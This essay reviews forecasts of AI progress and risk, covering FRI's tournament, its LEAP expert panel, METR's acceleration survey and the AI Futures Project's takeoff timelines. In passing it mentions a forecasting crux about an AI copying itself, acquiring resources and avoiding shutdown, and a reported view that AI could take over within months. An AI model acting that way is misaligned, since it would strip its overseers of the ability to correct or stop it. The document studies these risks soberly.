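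Participants complained about the format. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then waiting, usually more than a week, for feedback from a dozen mostly anonymous users. 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Karger thinks these dropouts did little to distort the final numbers, since those who stayed barely changed their forecasts.

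How FRI chose the experts is a more serious problem. It recruited partly through its own professional networks, and 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. The expert medians therefore can't represent the views of AI researchers in general. Selection also affected the superforecasters to some extent, since three told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the risks weren't real.

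Estimates of very small probabilities can depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey, members of the public first put AI extinction by 2100 at 2 percent. After FRI showed them the odds of some rare events, their median fell to one in 30 million. FRI had not tried this on superforecasters or experts when Karger gave the interview, so nobody could say how much the way FRI asked had affected the superforecasters' 0.38 percent or the experts' 3 percent.

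### The adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) next tested whether people would converge if they focused only on AI. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were AI experts worried about the risk from AI, whom FRI found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work, and the median worried expert spent 31. FRI published the results in March 2024.

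The follow-up made little difference to the forecasts. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried experts' fell from 25 to 20 percent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably did not cause the disagreement.

The two sides also did not disagree mainly about the next few years. FRI asked them for "cruxes", events observable by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave this about a 1 percent chance, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. FRI expected that learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the disagreement. Near-term economic effects and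 progress in many AI abilities were weak cruxes.

Much of the dispute concerned what happens after AI reaches human level. Both sides thought that AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90 percent chance and the worried experts 88 percent. But they differed on how long AI would then take to get far beyond humans in every relevant domain, a period close to the one between AGI and superintelligence. They also differed on how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

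The worried experts' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics were 90 percent sure of powerful AI by 2100, so they seem to have expected at least 350 years between the two. This is the closest FRI came to measuring the gap between AGI and superintelligence, and it would be a very slow takeoff. But a superintelligence could surpass humans and never displace them if people kept it under control, so the sceptics' late date may reflect their confidence in human control as much as their doubt about fast progress. FRI listed the sceptics' timeline for superintelligence as an open question.

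Some sceptics gave reasons to expect slow progress. They thought that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people even after AI could do most cognitive work. They also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the worried experts started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

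The two sides were much closer in their forecasts for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried experts a 40 percent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within that time. The worried experts placed most of this danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over centuries.

### The first scores

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored forecasts on the 38 of 172 XPT questions that had known answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

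AI progressed faster than both groups expected. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three benchmarks (MATH for competition mathematics, MMLU for exam questions in many subjects and QuALITY for reading comprehension) and to AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
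| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts forecast clearly better than the superforecasters here, though still not well. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply a probability for the whole set about 65 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts would. The experts' real advantage is smaller because the outcomes are correlated, since rapid progress in language models makes all four more likely.

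Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The two groups tied overall but were strong on different topics, so the tie is a poor reason to trust their AI forecasts equally.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

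FRI found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. It had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run views to trust. Karger had predicted a muddled result a year earlier, because people who disagreed about risk had made similar short-run forecasts.

The scores also don't settle how fast takeoff will be. They show that superforecasters underestimated the pace of progress toward AGI, but someone who accepts this can still believe that the economy will absorb AGI gradually. The questions due in 2030 will again test forecasts of progress toward AGI. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and AI experts gave it 9 percent.

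## The expert panel of 2025 and 2026 and the progress that overtook it

Participants in the 2022 tournament made their forecasts just before ChatGPT appeared, and most of their questions will stay open for years. For its newer project, LEAP, FRI surveys a standing panel every month, so it can ask about new developments and record how people change their minds. LEAP began in the summer of 2025 and published its first results that November, with a panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Its questions cover how capable AI will become and by when, but not how long the gap between AGI and superintelligence will be.

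"Expert" here covers more than AI researchers. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts in August and September 2025, including about 60 each from economics, computer science and industry, and 97 think tank researchers. The experts also disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed about half of the variation in expert forecasts to differences between people and half to each person's own uncertainty. They added that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

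### A vote mistaken for a probability

LEAP uses three scenarios for AI in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes AI in the slow scenario as only a capable assistant to human workers, and AI in the rapid scenario as able to match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The moderate scenario lies in between. The rapid scenario is close to Metaculus's definition of superintelligence, so a forecast of its probability would be valuable evidence.

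The survey asked experts what share of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best description of what had happened. The average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to choose "rapid". FRI reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030, but it is a forecast of how the panel will vote.

The two numbers can be far apart. If *p* is the probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and *b* the share who would choose it even if it didn't, then:

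expected share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Suppose 80 percent of panelists would recognise rapid progress if it happened, and 20 percent would report it even if it didn't. Expecting 23 percent of panelists to report rapid progress then implies a probability of only 5 percent that it happens. If 60 percent would recognise it and nobody would report it mistakenly, the same answer implies 38 percent. The published figure is therefore a poor guide to how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

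Readers raised the problem in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, a post by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). A blogger called titotal discussed the problem with FRI and wrote a full explanation. In response, FRI reworded the result in both the report and the post.

Later waves avoided the difficulty by using the scenarios as conditions for other forecasts. In Wave 9, in May and June 2026, FRI asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 percent if progress to 2030 was slow and 10 percent if it was rapid. For a catastrophe by 2030, the figures were 0.08 and 1 percent. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. But AI is also more capable in 2030 in the rapid scenario, so the forecasts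 don't show how much of the added risk comes from speed and how much from capability.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the next wave, which shifted the focus to AI's benefits. The forecasts for a scenario of rapid progress included a ten-year increase in life expectancy.

### Will AI speed up AI research?

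In August 2025, METR, a group that tests AI models, published a small pilot survey it had run with FRI (METR 2025). This was the FRI project closest to a takeoff question. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that the pace of AI progress would triple at some point before 2029, with two years bringing as much progress as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

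The survey measured progress in "effective compute", meaning how much more computing power developers would have needed to match a newer model using the older model's algorithms. If the newer model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms halve the amount needed, effective compute has risen fourfold. Because these gains multiply, if effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, tripling the pace would mean growing a thousandfold a year for two years.

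The median expert gave a tripling a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. METR then asked them to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18 percent and the experts' to 20.5 percent, so most of the disagreement disappeared. Supposing a high score on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, made little difference to either group's estimate, since many already expected AI to master it by 2027. When asked to suppose that a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought a tripling more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

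The groups disagreed far more about what would follow. METR asked about extreme events such as world energy consumption doubling or halving in a single year. The experts' median probability was above 18 percent for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. The groups still disagreed when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. The experts generally thought a threefold acceleration would mean that AGI had arrived, whereas the superforecasters were split on that and expected physical limits and human intervention to restrain the effects. Forecasts in the XPT were similarly divided in 2022, when both groups expected AGI this century but only the experts gave explosive growth much of a chance.

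Eighteen people are too few for precise estimates, and their answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. METR also chose the experts for their experience in machine learning or in forecasting AI, so they don't represent the field.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed the full panel about AI research and development in Wave 4, between November 20 and December 20, 2025. According to its report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, FRI designed the questions around the idea that AI could improve AI and so set off an explosion in capabilities. For one question, panelists forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent within weeks.

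This miss is a little less dramatic than it looks. As a comment on FRI's post explains, the relevant set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added two problems to those some AI had solved. But according to Todd, who took part in LEAP, the best score had reached 53 percent by the end of 2025, so the forecast was much too low even allowing for a small test.

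The experts' business forecasts in Wave 4 were also restrained. They expected the leading AI companies' value per employee to rise about 40 percent, from $14.2 million to $20 million, by the end of 2030. They would probably have expected a larger increase if they had thought AI would soon do most of the companies' research.

### AGI by the middle of the century

In Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, FRI asked directly about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked whether more than half of LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The outcome again depends on a vote, but this time respondents gave a probability.

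Experts and superforecasters both gave a median of 80 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Assuming that it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with quartiles at 2039 and 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying by the 80 percent gives the experts' overall chance of AGI:

By 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%

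By 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%

By 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The experts' probability of AGI doesn't reach 50 percent until the late 2050s, so "AGI by 2050" overstates their confidence. The Metaculus median for general AI is about 25 years earlier, though that question uses a different set of tests.

FRI's AGI is far more capable than the weak AGI from which Metaculus measures the gap to superintelligence. It already outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every desk job, so it has only the best tenth and human physical skills left to surpass. Someone who accepts the LEAP dates could therefore expect a short gap simply because it is measured from a later starting point.

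Experts and superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society. FRI asked panelists to place AI in 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. Among people who answered in both the summer of 2025 and Wave 8, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed, going from 7.18 to 7.25. Individually, 74 percent of respondents stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

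On average, the experts in Wave 8 gave AI a 35 percent chance of reaching at least Level 9 by 2040, well above the 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 that their medians imply. Part of the difference arises because a few very high answers raise an average more than a median. Some panelists may also think that AI can rival agriculture in importance without meeting FRI's definition of AGI. If they are right, the world could change a great deal before AGI arrives.

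The superforecasters are also no longer the more conservative group on some questions. In Wave 4, FRI found that experts tended to expect more progress where the two groups disagreed. By Wave 8, the superforecasters expected AGI sooner than the experts did, and they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' forecast.

### Forecasts against events

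The table compares forecasts made from the summer of 2025 onward with what happened. A "time horizon" is the length of software task that an AI completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem | 60% by 2040 (experts) | September 2026 |
| Hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro | 14% in 2026 (experts) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
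| METR time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The mathematics forecast was the furthest off. The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions, each with a million-dollar award, and mathematicians had solved only one before AI. According to Todd, AI first solved one in September 2026, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. If the experts' 60 percent was spread evenly over the years to 2040, they gave each year about a 4 percent chance, and the solution came about a year after they answered.

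Other forecasters did no better. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027 at 7 percent. He also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for this was about 2054. He thinks he overestimated the gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and producing new insights.

The time-horizon forecast went out of date while people were still answering the survey. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Eighteen days later, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. AI then had almost eight months left to pass the year-end forecasts.

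Todd ranks the groups by their accuracy over 18 months and puts company leaders first, though they were mostly a little too optimistic. AI experts came next, somewhat ahead of the superforecasters and the public. He suggests that reading the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none.

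### Does faster progress mean a shorter gap?

Forecasters who underestimate AI progress do not necessarily overestimate the gap between AGI and superintelligence. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in ten years and superintelligence in fifteen. If progress is twice as fast throughout, they arrive after five and seven and a half years, and the gap halves. But if AI is three years further along than the forecaster thought and then advances at the expected pace, both dates move up by three years and the gap is still five years. The gap could even lengthen if only mathematics and programming beat expectations, because AI might pass an easy test of AGI early but master everything else no sooner than expected.

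Todd seems to have underestimated how fast AI would improve on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. He expected AI to score 32 percent at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, a climb of at least three years. Scores instead rose from 40 to 94 percent in the nine months to September 2026. He was wrong partly because he had not fully appreciated that going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step for AI as going from 10 to 20, so steady progress looks like a sudden jump in the middle of the scale. He had also half expected the faster trend that began in 2024 to fade, but it continued.

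LEAP's experts apparently expected a slowdown too. Their median forecast for the METR time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which implies doubling about every seven months from the 1.5 hours at the start of the survey. But their median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. That takes only one and a quarter more doublings, so each would last two and a half years or more. These medians come from separate questions, and few panelists may have checked that their answers were consistent. Still, anyone who expects progress to slow just when AI begins to do more of the research will probably also expect a long gap between AGI and superintelligence. There is no sign of the slowdown so far.

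The evidence is weaker for the other abilities superintelligence requires. Mathematics and coding are unusually good subjects for training AI because a computer can check a proof or run a program, and the forecasts that failed worst were about these subjects. Those failures give good reason to expect a shorter path to an AI that does AI research, but less reason to expect a shorter path from there to one that surpasses the best surgeons and managers.

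### Superhuman researchers in 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, thinks the second path will be short too. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence in one year. The scenario's *Takeoff Forecast* acknowledges that estimates of takeoff speed have to include intuitive judgment because there is too little evidence to extrapolate. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. If that continued, the same takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July the group's estimate of the pace had risen to about 75 percent.

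Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even under the most aggressive version of their model, the probability of a speedup that large by November 2026 had been less than 4 percent.

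They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This means, roughly, that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that "top-expert-dominating AI" will arrive before 2028. Such AI would be better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. That is a higher standard than FRI's AGI, to which LEAP's experts had given about a 20 percent chance by 2039.

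On these forecasts, the step from superhuman researcher to top-expert-dominating AI could easily take less than a year. One of the simple models in the post, by the researcher Tom Davidson, puts superintelligence about a year away. It assumes that better software can drive an intelligence explosion without more hardware. Superhuman researchers would come first, sometime in 2027, so the model leaves only months between them and superintelligence. The Metaculus median is 28 months, but it counts from weak AGI to an endpoint that includes physical skills.

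The group's dates have moved a lot. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, put the chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029 at 50 percent. The November update relies more on METR's estimate for a single company than on any other evidence.

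Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks AI accounts for less of Anthropic's speed-up. The company has probably also given its researchers more computing power for experiments, and in one model twice the usual amount would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. He also doubts the staff polls in which Anthropic's researchers reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. Even a sevenfold gain would imply the company would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40 percent of headcount to keep frontier AI. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to working about 1.3 times as fast, and to overall progress about 1.1 times as fast.

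METR's estimate can also provide an early check on the 2025 pilot, if the two measure progress in comparable ways. The last two-year period that could count begins in January 2027. If AI progress runs at twice the old rate in 2027, it would have to run at four times the old rate in 2028 to average three times over the period. The superforecasters' 8 percent looks low now, but progress would still have to accelerate a good deal more to triple.

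Tadepalli also objects that even if METR's estimate of how much AI helps with AI research is right, it does not show that a superhuman researcher could quickly build an AI that is superhuman at everything else. Collecting data in other fields may take years however good the researcher is. He finds this bottleneck plausible but says he has not studied it enough to take a firm position.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with the AI Futures Project that a superhuman AI researcher would soon build an AI that can do all white-collar work. It disagrees about the date, and puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Mowshowitz also reports that Paul Christiano, whose test for a slow takeoff Metaculus uses, now thinks that AI could take over within six to 12 months. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the years that follow will directly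 test Tadepalli's bottleneck. He will have been right to doubt the step from AI researcher to AI that can do all white-collar work if an AI that runs its own laboratory still cannot match the best lawyers or doctors by 2030.
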